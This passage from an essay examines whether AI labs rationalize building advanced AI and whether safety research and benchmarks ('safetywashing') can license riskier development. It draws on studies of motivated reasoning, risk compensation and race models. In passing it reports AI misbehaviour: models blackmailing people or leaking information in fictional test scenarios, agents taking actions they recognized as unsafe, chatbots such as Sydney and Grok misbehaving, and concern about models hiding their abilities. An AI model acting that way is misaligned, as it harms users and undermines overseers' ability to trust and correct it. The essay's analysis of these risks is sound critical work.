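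In one example, a newspaper seller hands a customer a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. The customer keeps it, telling herself that the seller is a fool, that last week's papers were wet, and that almost everyone would do the same. If she had seen someone else keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Her mistake is to let her wish for the money decide which reasons are good enough. She is not deliberately lying, which would not count as rationalization. Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is not always a mistake either, since people often do this with well-founded intuitions.

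Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions for detecting rationalization. Would the person still have believed the conclusion if her reasons for it had not been available? And would she have found those reasons too weak if she had not wanted to reach that conclusion? If both answers are yes, she is probably rationalizing. They do not treat this as proof, because a biased reasoner sometimes gives up when she can't find a plausible argument, and sometimes happens to find a good one.

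A rationalization can therefore have a true conclusion. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What is "Rationalization"?*, points out that someone with a sound argument may still be rationalizing. A person may also start with a rationalization and later find good reasons, which become the real basis of the belief. Conversely, a company's founder might talk himself into thinking that building AI is right, and employees who trust his judgement might then reason honestly from it. The company's position would rest on a rationalization even if nobody still working there was rationalizing.

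### Why the origin of a belief can matter

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim merely because of how someone came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but chemists accepted it because the evidence supported it. Similarly, the fact that building AI makes lab executives rich doesn't refute the case for building it, and anyone who can check every premise of that case can ignore who profits.

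But few people can check every premise, and when they can't, the origin of a belief may be some evidence of its quality. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) calls an influence irrelevant if it has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Her example is G. A. Cohen, the philosopher behind the kidnapper example, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a distinction about language that those from Harvard tended to reject, though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

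Irrelevant influences on belief are common, and most are harmless. For example, someone may know when David Hume was born only because they happened to study philosophy. Vavova argues that an influence should lower a person's confidence when it is evidence of error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it even before looking at a map.

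Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, extends this kind of reasoning to self-interest. One of his examples is a billionaire who sincerely believes, on the basis of sophisticated arguments, that income tax is theft. Worsnip's argument has three premises:

1. If a belief is suspiciously convenient, that is some evidence that motivated reasoning produced it.
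2. Evidence that motivated reasoning produced a belief is some evidence that the belief is irrational.
3. People who get evidence that a belief of theirs is irrational should become less confident in it.

It follows that people should become less confident in their suspiciously convenient beliefs. In motivated reasoning, the wish to believe something affects which evidence people look for and how heavily they weigh it, usually without their noticing. Worsnip supports the first premise by arguing that motivated reasoning is common and would lead the billionaire to exactly this belief, while unbiased reasoning would reach it only by coincidence. A pattern of convenient beliefs is harder to explain as coincidence. If the heads of several labs each conclude that their own lab is the safest, for example, at most one of them can be right.

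Some philosophers reject the third premise. On their view, only the evidence should determine whether people keep a convenient belief. Ronald Dworkin said that someone whose upbringing led to a well-supported belief could count this as good luck. But biased people cannot easily follow this advice, because motivated reasoning usually feels like following the evidence. Worsnip's conclusion is also modest, since he asks people to lower their confidence in a convenient belief, not necessarily to give it up.

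Outsiders who must rely on a lab's judgement may need to lower their confidence in it a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An impartial assessor calls safe models safe 90 per cent of the time and unsafe models safe 10 per cent of the time. When this assessor says "safe", the chance that the model is safe rises from 50 to 90 per cent. An assessor who wants to release the model might instead say "safe" for 95 per cent of safe models and 60 per cent of unsafe ones. The chance that the model is safe then rises to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61 per cent.

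But if the biased assessor says "unsafe", the chance that the model is unsafe rises to 89 per cent, almost as high as if the impartial assessor had said so. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to a lab's admissions against its own interest than to its reassurances. The lab's motives matter less if it publishes enough for others to repeat its tests.

### What the experiments found

Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a 2002 experiment in which Gordon Hodson and colleagues asked participants to judge college applicants. Some applicants had high test scores and mediocre school records, and others had the reverse. Participants who scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to rate Black applicants lower than white ones and to say that whichever qualification the Black applicant lacked mattered more. They seem to have chosen their standards to fit a verdict they had already reached.

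Intelligence and expertise seem to offer little protection against rationalization. A 2013 review by Keith Stanovich and colleagues found that people's tendency to favour their own side was largely independent of cognitive ability. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and to other people. The order of the dilemmas swayed the philosophers as much as the others, and the philosophers were at least as likely to then endorse general principles that made their judgements look consistent. Frontier labs employ many clever people who have thought hard about ethics, but these results suggest that this is no reason to trust their judgement about their own conduct. Introspection may not help either. People tend to think they are less biased than others, so someone who checks for bias and finds none may end up more confident.

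Psychologists have found signs of motivated reasoning on topics from the death penalty to the health effects of caffeine, so there is little doubt that it exists. But Schwitzgebel and Ellis concede that there is no straightforward way to measure how often people rationalize in everyday life. Some experiments are also ambiguous, because people who start with different beliefs can reasonably interpret the same evidence differently.

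People can also avoid evidence altogether. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, studied this with a game. A player could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. When players knew these payments, 74 per cent chose the fair split. In another version, a coin flip had decided whether to swap the stranger's two payments, and a swap made the $6 option best for both. Players could click a button to find out for free, but about half did not. When the payments had not been swapped, only 37 per cent of players chose the fair split.

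Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether players were just avoiding an extra click. They repeated the experiment with folders and envelopes, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Fair choices still fell from 78 to 22 per cent. The study was small, with 54 students, only half of whom made the decisions, but larger ones point the same way. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), which drew on 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40 per cent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and that altruistic behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points. The effect is smaller than in the original experiment, but it is the best-supported finding discussed here.

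The explanation is less certain. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, point out that the original paper did not specify whether people want an excuse to offer others or one to offer themselves. Either way, a lab that never tests whether its model could help someone build a weapon has a similar excuse. The lab's is even easier to defend than the players', because real tests take time and money, which gives it a respectable reason not to run them.

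Moral licensing is the tendency to behave worse after doing something good. If it is real, safety work might make people at a lab feel entitled to take more risks. In a 2001 experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that participants who had first picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. In *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015), Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated a fairly small effect, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations (*d* = 0.31) between the average behaviour of people who had first done something good and those who had not.

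Published studies of moral licensing showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that the estimate was too high. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this with two methods. One gave an effect of 0.18 and the other −0.05, which is practically zero.

New experiments have further weakened the evidence for moral licensing. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) registered their methods in advance and repeated a random selection of earlier experiments online, with samples two and a half times as large. Licensing appeared in 73 per cent of the original findings but only 8 per cent of the replications. In another 20 per cent of the replications, people who had behaved well went on to behave better. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated one of Monin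 and Miller's studies with 932 Americans. They found almost no effect on choices about ethnicity (*d* between 0.02 and 0.08) and an effect in the opposite direction on choices about gender (between −0.50 and −0.38).

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and corrected for publication bias. The licensing effect was moderate when other people were watching (0.51 on a scale very similar to *d*) and absent when nobody was (−0.01). People may feel free to behave worse once others think well of them, which would explain why online replications tend to fail. But the watched and unwatched experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

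The idea that safety work privately eases researchers' consciences therefore has little experimental support. A public reputation for safety might still make it easier for a company to behave badly, but these experiments studied individuals. No study appears to have tested any of the three effects on AI developers. Most participants were students, online workers or other members of the public making small or imaginary decisions, whereas people at labs decide in teams, with billions of dollars at stake. The experiments are a reason to look for self-serving reasoning at the labs, but they cannot show how common it is.

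### Five tests

People are poor judges of their own bias, so it is better to use tests that others can at least partly apply. Five questions are useful for arguments about building AI:

1. Would the conclusion survive if the reasoner gained nothing from it?
2. Does the reasoner examine arguments on both sides equally hard?
3. Did the reasoner say in advance what would make them stop?
4. Does the case depend on thinking badly of rivals?
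5. Does the reasoner accept the burdens that the argument implies?

A bad answer is evidence of rationalization, but it does not show that the conclusion is false.

We can't know what someone would believe without their salary and shares, but we can check whether people without that financial stake accept the same argument. Scott Alexander runs no lab and still defends careful building, which counts in the argument's favour. But he defends it only as a fallback, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic would not want a pause even if the world could agree on one. Self-interest might explain the difference, but so might Amodei's greater knowledge of the technology or higher hopes for its benefits. A researcher with a job offer can try a similar test by asking what they would tell a friend who had the same offer from a lab the researcher disliked.

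The test of equal scrutiny applies well to safety evaluations. Suppose a lab checks whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the staff would spend two weeks looking for flaws in the test after an alarming result, they should spend as long looking after a reassuring one. People can still use what they already know to decide how closely to check a result. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a study by ice cream manufacturers which finds that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life, and readers would be right to look especially hard for its flaws. But extra suspicion needs a better reason than disliking the result. Amodei argued in detail against a pause in 2023, but Zvi Mowshowitz thinks he asserts that AI will turn out well without arguing for it. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei has examined the argument for a pause more closely than a premise his own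 company needs.

A stopping condition protects against reasons that change while the conclusion stays the same. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and are happier for it. Many said this was wrong because of birth defects, then because it would harm the relationship, and finally said they knew it was wrong but could not explain why. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these results, since people can be right about something they cannot explain.

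A lab could follow the same pattern. It might refuse to pause while its models are weak because researchers would learn little from them, and refuse again when they are strong because rivals are close behind. Each reason might be good at the time, but together they would rule out ever pausing. Amodei's support in 2026 for slowing down is some evidence that he does not reason this way. His statement that Anthropic would stop if it lost confidence in building AI safely is a weak condition unless the company says what evidence would change its mind. A stronger condition would be a promise not to train a larger model until outside testers can tell whether the current one is hiding its abilities. Only the labs' conduct can show whether they will keep to the conditions in their safety policies when doing so is expensive.

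Judgments about rivals are the hardest to make fairly. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic may have been right to distrust the labs that came before theirs, but such beliefs are flattering and hard to check. The inequality for total risk shows how much the case for a new lab depends on them. If the lab is exactly as dangerous as its rivals and does not change how they behave, its entry makes no difference to the total. If instead it has a one-in-three chance of reaching superintelligence first, and its entry makes the rivals hurry, raising their risk from 20 to 22 per cent, its own risk must be below 16 per cent for its entry to reduce the total. A lab that justifies its entry by being safer than its rivals should be able to say how much safer it needs to be and give evidence that it meets that standard.

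The test of burdens builds on Gardiner's challenge about what people owe when they cause an emergency. He adds that they owe even more if they let the crisis develop partly because they knew others would have to step in. People who believe an argument for its stated reasons should accept all its consequences, including those that burden them. For example, labs say that useful safety research requires frontier models. If so, independent researchers need access to them too, even when they might find something embarrassing. A lab that uses this premise to justify building but keeps outsiders away from its models accepts only the consequence that benefits it.

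### Critics have interests too

The same questions apply to people who accuse the labs of rationalizing. A rival that dismisses Anthropic's safety work as self-serving may win customers or recruits by doing so. Campaign groups can raise money more easily when the danger looks urgent and the companies look unethical. Funders may have interests on both sides. Jaan Tallinn, for example, has funded a great deal of AI safety work and led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

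Worsnip's examples of convenient beliefs include a socialist politician with close ties to American trade unions. Many economists tell him that the trade barriers the unions want keep people in developing countries poor. He is convinced that the economists are wrong and that free trade would hurt those people too, so he doesn't have to choose between two groups he cares about. People on both sides of the argument about AI hold similarly convenient beliefs. A lab may think that moving fast is best for safety, for its investors and for democracy. A critic may think that AI is terribly dangerous and also that its benefits are mostly hype, so that we would lose nothing by stopping.

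Campaigners for a pause should therefore examine their own proposal as closely as they examine the labs' plans, including what would happen if a country cheated. They should say what would change their minds about a lab, such as clear evidence that its rivals had copied an expensive safeguard. They can reasonably think that avoiding a catastrophe justifies a pause, but they should admit that if AI would speed up the discovery of cures, some people will die during the delay who would otherwise have lived.

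An accusation of rationalizing can itself be a rationalization, because it gives the accuser an excuse not to answer the argument. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe how this can lead to a cycle of distrust, in which each person sees the other's bias more easily than their own and takes the other's accusation as a further sign of bias. Critics can avoid some of this by making a case that would hold even if everyone at the labs were sincere. A case against Anthropic that depends on its leaders being greedy is weak, since honest people can also build something dangerous.

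AI developers and their critics both have interests that can bias them, but developers tend to have more money at stake. Early employees of a successful lab may own shares worth many millions of dollars, while most campaigners earn ordinary salaries. But someone who has spent years warning about AI may find it as hard to admit a mistake as someone who has spent years building it. A lab's mistakes have more direct consequences, because it can act on a biased judgement by training or releasing a model, while a critic must first persuade somebody with the power to stop it.

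## How safety results can turn into permission to build

A safety team can do good work, report it honestly, and still lead its lab to build something dangerous that the lab would otherwise have left alone. Invented numbers make it easier to see when this involves bad reasoning. Suppose a developer gains 10 if a new system works as intended and loses 100 if it fails. If the chance of failure is *p*, the expected value of building is

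10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

This is positive only if *p* is below 10/110, or about 9.1 per cent. At first the risk is 12 per cent. Then new safety research arrives, and one of three things happens.

| | Without the research | With the research | Risk to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research works | Does not build at 12% | Builds at 8% | Rises from 0 to 8% |
| The developer overrates the research | Does not build at 12% | Builds at 11%, believing it is 6% | Rises from 0 to 11% |
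| The developer would have built anyway | Builds at 12% | Builds at 8% | Falls from 12% to 8% |

When the research works, building has an expected value of +1.2. The public faces a new risk, but building is still the better choice if the gain of 10 and the loss of 100 cover everybody's gains and losses. When the developer overrates the research, it expects to gain 3.4, but the true expected value is −2.1. A developer might build even at a 12 per cent risk, without the research, if staying out would mean losing customers to a rival. If that loss is 5, building has the smaller expected loss, 3.2. The developer would then have built anyway, so the research simply helps.

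A developer's judgement is distorted only if they overrate the research, and even that may be an honest mistake. Overrating it is a rationalization if the wish to build produced the low estimate of risk. A critic who shows that safety work led to a launch has therefore not shown that anyone deceived themselves.

Another developer might count only its own losses. If a failure would mean losses of 10 for the company and 90 for everyone else, building looks worthwhile to the company whenever 10 − 20*p* is positive, which is at any risk below 50 per cent. Honest research that cut the risk from 55 to 45 per cent would persuade this company to start a project with an expected value of −39.5 for everyone together. Better research would not correct the company's mistake, because it may know the risk exactly and still ignore other people's losses. This is moral corruption in Gardiner's sense if its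 staff have talked themselves into thinking that the other 90 is not their concern, and ordinary selfishness if they know it is and don't care.

### Techniques that make products sell

Safety research can also raise the gain from building. If a safety technique made the system in the example worth 20 instead of 10, the developer would build at any risk below 20/120, or 16.7 per cent. The developer would then build at a 12 per cent risk, even though the system was no safer than before.

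Some critics think this happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, as a step towards aligning more capable systems. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use feedback from real people immediately instead of simulating it. Christiano's team later refined the method for language models until it seemed ready for products. OpenAI then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which had 100 million monthly users two months after its release, according to analysts at the bank UBS.

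Christiano defended work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He thought researchers could make little progress on harder alignment problems until they had a basic method working. He also argued that more ambitious proposals use many of the same ingredients, and that a working system lets researchers check whether the failures they fear actually occur.

He accepted that RLHF made AI more useful, but he thought it had little effect on profits at the time, because simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. He also thought that others would increasingly have developed it anyway. He compared slowing AI down by keeping it unhelpful to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. Later investment might also make up some of any delay, since people who had underestimated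 AI for longer would invest more suddenly once they noticed what it could do. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He said RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier model that had caused much less excitement. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because its chat window was convenient and the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

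Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano could accept that estimate, and guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have been delayed by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the effect was larger, because much of the new money would go to companies trying to build the most powerful systems. He also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in February 2023 that he called it economically unviable. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, the simpler methods were worse substitutes for RLHF than they had seemed.

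In response to Christiano's defence, another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did little good, and if they would not have, it sped up a dangerous technology. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. He was right, but the same reasoning applies to RLHF's commercial effects. Anyone who discounts a technique's harm because others would have developed it anyway must also discount its benefit.

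These figures are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. But he wrote that improvements to RLHF are not automatically progress on alignment, and he wanted researchers to justify their work by explaining which important failure it would address. A lab that counted every improvement in its chatbot's politeness as safety research would not meet that standard.

### Perceived and actual safety

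Remmelt Ellen, a co-organizer of the research programme AI Safety Camp, thinks that safety researchers at frontier labs do more harm than good. A lab can keep growing only while investors, customers, staff and regulators let it. Most of these people cannot inspect its models, so they rely on how safe the models seem. Ellen believes that nobody can make general-purpose AI safe at anything like the current rate of growth, because it encounters too many different inputs and settings. If so, safety research at the labs would add almost nothing to actual safety but would still make the labs look responsible. Reassured outsiders would not demand the limits on AI development that Ellen thinks could work.

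The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but each is doubtful. Safeguards that would fail against a superintelligence might work on weaker systems for long enough to get valuable help from them, including with safety research. And outsiders who cannot judge a model usually cannot judge a safety team either. A mediocre team with good publicity might reassure a regulator about as well as an excellent one. In that case, a talented researcher who joins the lab changes its safety more than its reputation. When a critic raised this argument, Ellen called it fair.

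Researchers who monitor a model for dangerous abilities may alarm outsiders instead of reassuring them. Ellen suspects that labs can turn even this alarm into marketing, because customers may see a team that looks for dangerous abilities as a sign that the product is powerful.

In a more modest version of Ellen's argument, safety research can be useful but people overrate the results, like the developer who believed the risk was 6 per cent when it was 11. Suppose a lab publishes a paper on a filter that blocks nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. The paper may be accurate and the filter valuable, but neither is evidence about whether the model would deceive its operators. If a minister reads about the filter and concludes that the lab has its models under control, the paper has raised confidence by more than the filter reduced the risk. The researchers can limit this effect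 by stating prominently which dangers their work does not address.

### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) reaches a conclusion similar to Ellen's without assuming that safety is unattainable. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see a serious unsolved problem, but they may well release it while illegible problems remain. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

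For example, suppose a system has a visible flaw that carries a 12 per cent risk of disaster and a hidden one that carries a 10 per cent risk. The developer with the 9.1 per cent limit sees only the first flaw and waits. Researchers then reduce the risk from that flaw to 2 per cent. The developer now has no reason to wait and builds the system, although if the two flaws are independent, the true risk is about 12 per cent, which is still above the limit.

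Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little good or even harm, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. Dai had wanted more philosophers in alignment for years, yet felt bad on hearing that Joe Carlsmith was going to Anthropic to work on it, and reached this conclusion while wondering why. A few days later, Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list with examples of hidden problems. One is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy to avoid catastrophic mistakes, and another is that people tend to neglect risks when trying to do good.

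The argument assumes that leaders will wait if they see a serious problem. One commenter doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's Grok chatbot called itself MechaHitler. If leaders would go ahead regardless, like the developer who would have built anyway, then solving visible problems is useful and doesn't affect whether they build. The heads of several labs spoke in favour of a slower pace after the incidents of 2026, but that is only weak evidence that they would wait.

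Another commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that researchers who make AI more capable could use the same defense, since a capable system is dangerous only if someone builds or releases it too soon. Leaders may also notice some problems more easily because those problems are more serious, in which case moving researchers to obscure questions would waste their time. And some hidden problems may be impossible to study until researchers have solved the visible ones, which is roughly how Dai interprets Christiano's case for RLHF.

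The labs' own safety policies make Dai's concern more concrete. They tie safeguards to tests for particular dangers, which is better than relying on an executive's impression. But everyone at the company also learns from the list of tests which problems can hold up a release, and a danger that nobody thought to list will not delay one.

### Scores that rise with capability

Labs often support their safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. A higher score on a safety benchmark looks like evidence of lower risk. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such scores measure anything beyond what models gain by becoming more capable. If they don't, a company can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress in safety, which is what "safetywashing" means here.

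They first gave each model a single capability score based on its results on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results on a common scale and used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the combination that best captured the differences between models. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means more capable models always did worse on safety.

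| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
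| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the first four benchmarks in the table are hardly distinct from capability tests. Researchers use QuALITY to study how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors, but a model can improve on it just by reading better. The last two results are more worrying, because more capable models flattered users more and behaved worse in the games. Ren and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be better at knowing what is right but not at acting on it, though they warn against trusting such distinctions without measurements.

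The choice of measure can matter a lot even for a single property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. Across chat models, one measure of calibration had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. Another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96, because it also rewards correct answers. A lab that reported only the Brier score could show its models becoming steadily more honest about uncertainty by making them more knowledgeable. Gardiner's idea of selective attention fits this case well, since every number in such a report could be true.

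Ren and colleagues also found a misuse of BBQ, a test for stereotypes. BBQ includes questions whose answers are clear from the text, as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind reported scores on the clear questions as evidence of safety, even though those scores had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found the same problem with BBQ. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly. This doesn't prove any of them is faulty, because a word like "bias" can cover several things, but it does mean a company with many benchmarks to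 choose from can probably find one on which its model looks good.

Newer tests examine agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these tests on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' behaviour and judges which are unsafe. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. On a measure that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that models recognized as safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with those general knowledge scores.

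That second correlation was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had data on only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks (−0.64 across seven models) disappeared when they compared 18. *Safetywashing* used more models than these early samples, but they were the models of 2024, so its exact figures may not hold for current ones. Its general warning has held up better. Among 21 of the newer models, those that scored higher on knowledge tests were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports that in several of them agents recognized an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

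Safety gains that come from capability can still be real. A model that knows more medicine will give less dangerous medical advice. But the same model may also be able to do more harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which might help design a weapon when the much weaker GPT-2 could not. A company that releases a more powerful model because its safety scores have gone up may be giving those scores too much weight, even if it measured them correctly.

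### When safer steps lead to more risk

The developer whose research worked took a risk it had previously avoided. Economists call this risk compensation, or taking more risk because a protective measure has made each step safer. It differs from moral hazard, in which somebody else bears the harm. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, though the evidence is strong for NASCAR, where a little extra speed can win a race.

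Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, uses a simple model to show that people can more than cancel out a safety improvement while judging the risk correctly. Researchers outside a lab do an amount *S* of safety work. The lab then chooses how capable to make its AI, which Trammell calls *C*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab, and survival is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much the lab values life without the dangerous AI. The lab therefore tries to maximize

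(*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*).

The lab's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, provided that *S* is larger than *k*. If the lab values life without AI no more than a catastrophe, *k* is 0 and the chance of survival is always about 37 per cent, because the lab uses all the extra safety to build something more capable. Most people would set *k* above 0, and then raising *S* lowers the chance of survival. If *k* and *S* are both 1, the lab builds nothing dangerous and survival is certain. The chance of survival drops to 61 per cent when *S* rises to 2 and to 47 per cent when *S* rises to 4, though the lab is better off each time by its own reckoning.

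Aviation helps explain this result. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first models, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Safety work made flying common, and further safety work then made each flight much safer, which was possible because pilots gain little from being reckless. Compensation is strongest when fear is holding people back a great deal and they would gain a lot by taking more risk.

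In this model, more safety work reduces the lab's chance of survival whether the lab judges the risk correctly or is overconfident, but overconfidence makes that chance lower. If the lab believed that twice as much safety work existed as really did, its chance of survival with *S* at 2 would be 22 per cent instead of 61.

Trammell does not say how large the effect is in AI. One reader replied that labs in 2024 were not holding back much, so they had little caution to give up. Trammell largely agreed, but thought this might well change as systems became more dangerous. By that reasoning, risk compensation should become a bigger problem if labs start to restrain themselves, as their leaders proposed in 2026. Safety results would then be most likely to end a pause while it was doing some good.

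### Races between rivals

Competition complicates this further, because each side's best choice depends on what the other does. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology, and in every round it has a fixed chance of reaching the next level. It can wait or deploy any version up to the most capable one it knows how to build. More capable versions are more likely to win. But until a state reaches the top level, where the technology is completely safe, deploying the most capable version it can build is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

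A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's utility by an amount between 0 and 1, which represents the enmity between the two states, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster. They may still risk a disaster to try to win if the chance of one is low enough.

In one example, one state starts ahead and the penalty for losing is 0.3. If deploying the most capable version a state can build carries a disaster risk of more than about 20 per cent, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both deploy a less capable, safer version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most capable version they can. A safety improvement that cuts the risk of that version from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make the race more likely to end in disaster. Once both states are taking as much risk as they can,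 further safety improvements make disaster less likely, as they did with aeroplanes.

This matters for the race to the top, because the safety techniques that a careful lab publishes help if its rivals would have gone ahead anyway, but may backfire if fear was holding them back. Greater enmity between labs makes a race more dangerous overall, but it also makes safety improvements more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already less cautious. Supporting publication is therefore consistent with believing that the other labs are reckless, but anyone who hopes those labs will agree to slow down has more reason to worry about how they will use the techniques.

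Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is far behind may give up, and one that has caught up can compete with a version of the technology it understands. A capable state that is slightly behind a bitter rival has the most reason to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support. In the experiment, people chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind chose less safely.

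The model assumes that each side knows how advanced the other is, and where several outcomes are possible, Stafford and colleagues report the safest. Their main results still hold when they add more competitors, or when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. But unlike states, companies have to obey laws, their staff can move to a competitor, and several can make money at once. The model shows that making safety easier to achieve can make a race more dangerous, but not that this has happened among AI labs.

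### Research that gives reasons to stop

Safety research can also persuade a developer not to build. Suppose the developer in the first example believes the risk is 8 per cent and is about to go ahead, but a new test shows it is 15 per cent. If the developer accepts the result, it stops, and the public avoids a 15 per cent risk. Trammell recommends this kind of work when decision-makers underestimate a danger, and Dai's advice to make hidden problems visible has the same purpose. But a lab that fails the test of equal scrutiny would lose much of the benefit.

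Such research can also help developers agree on how dangerous a system is. If ten labs each estimate the risk separately, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to build first, and its estimate is probably too low. The reader who questioned Trammell's model thought much technical safety work reduces this problem by giving everyone a similar picture of the danger. This benefit could outweigh some risk compensation.

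Other defenders of safety research point out that some of it does not make AI more capable. Ren and colleagues want researchers to concentrate on properties that do not improve with capability, and to report how closely scores on each new benchmark correlate with capability. This would help with safetywashing, and researchers could avoid some of the commercial effects of RLHF by choosing work with little value to customers. But these choices do not answer Dai's argument, because the research that cut the risk from 12 to 8 per cent in the first example need not have made the system more capable or profitable, and it still led the developer to build.

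Trammell suggests choosing work that improves the safety of systems a lab was going to release anyway, but not of more powerful ones it has held back out of fear. This may be hard in practice, since a method that works on this year's model will often work on next year's.

Limiting capability directly would be more reliable. In Trammell's model, if a law or an agreement held capability (*C*) at 1, increasing safety work from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 61 to 78 per cent, because the lab could not respond by building a more powerful system. People who want safety research to reduce risk therefore have a reason to support limits on capability too.

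## The charge that safety is branding

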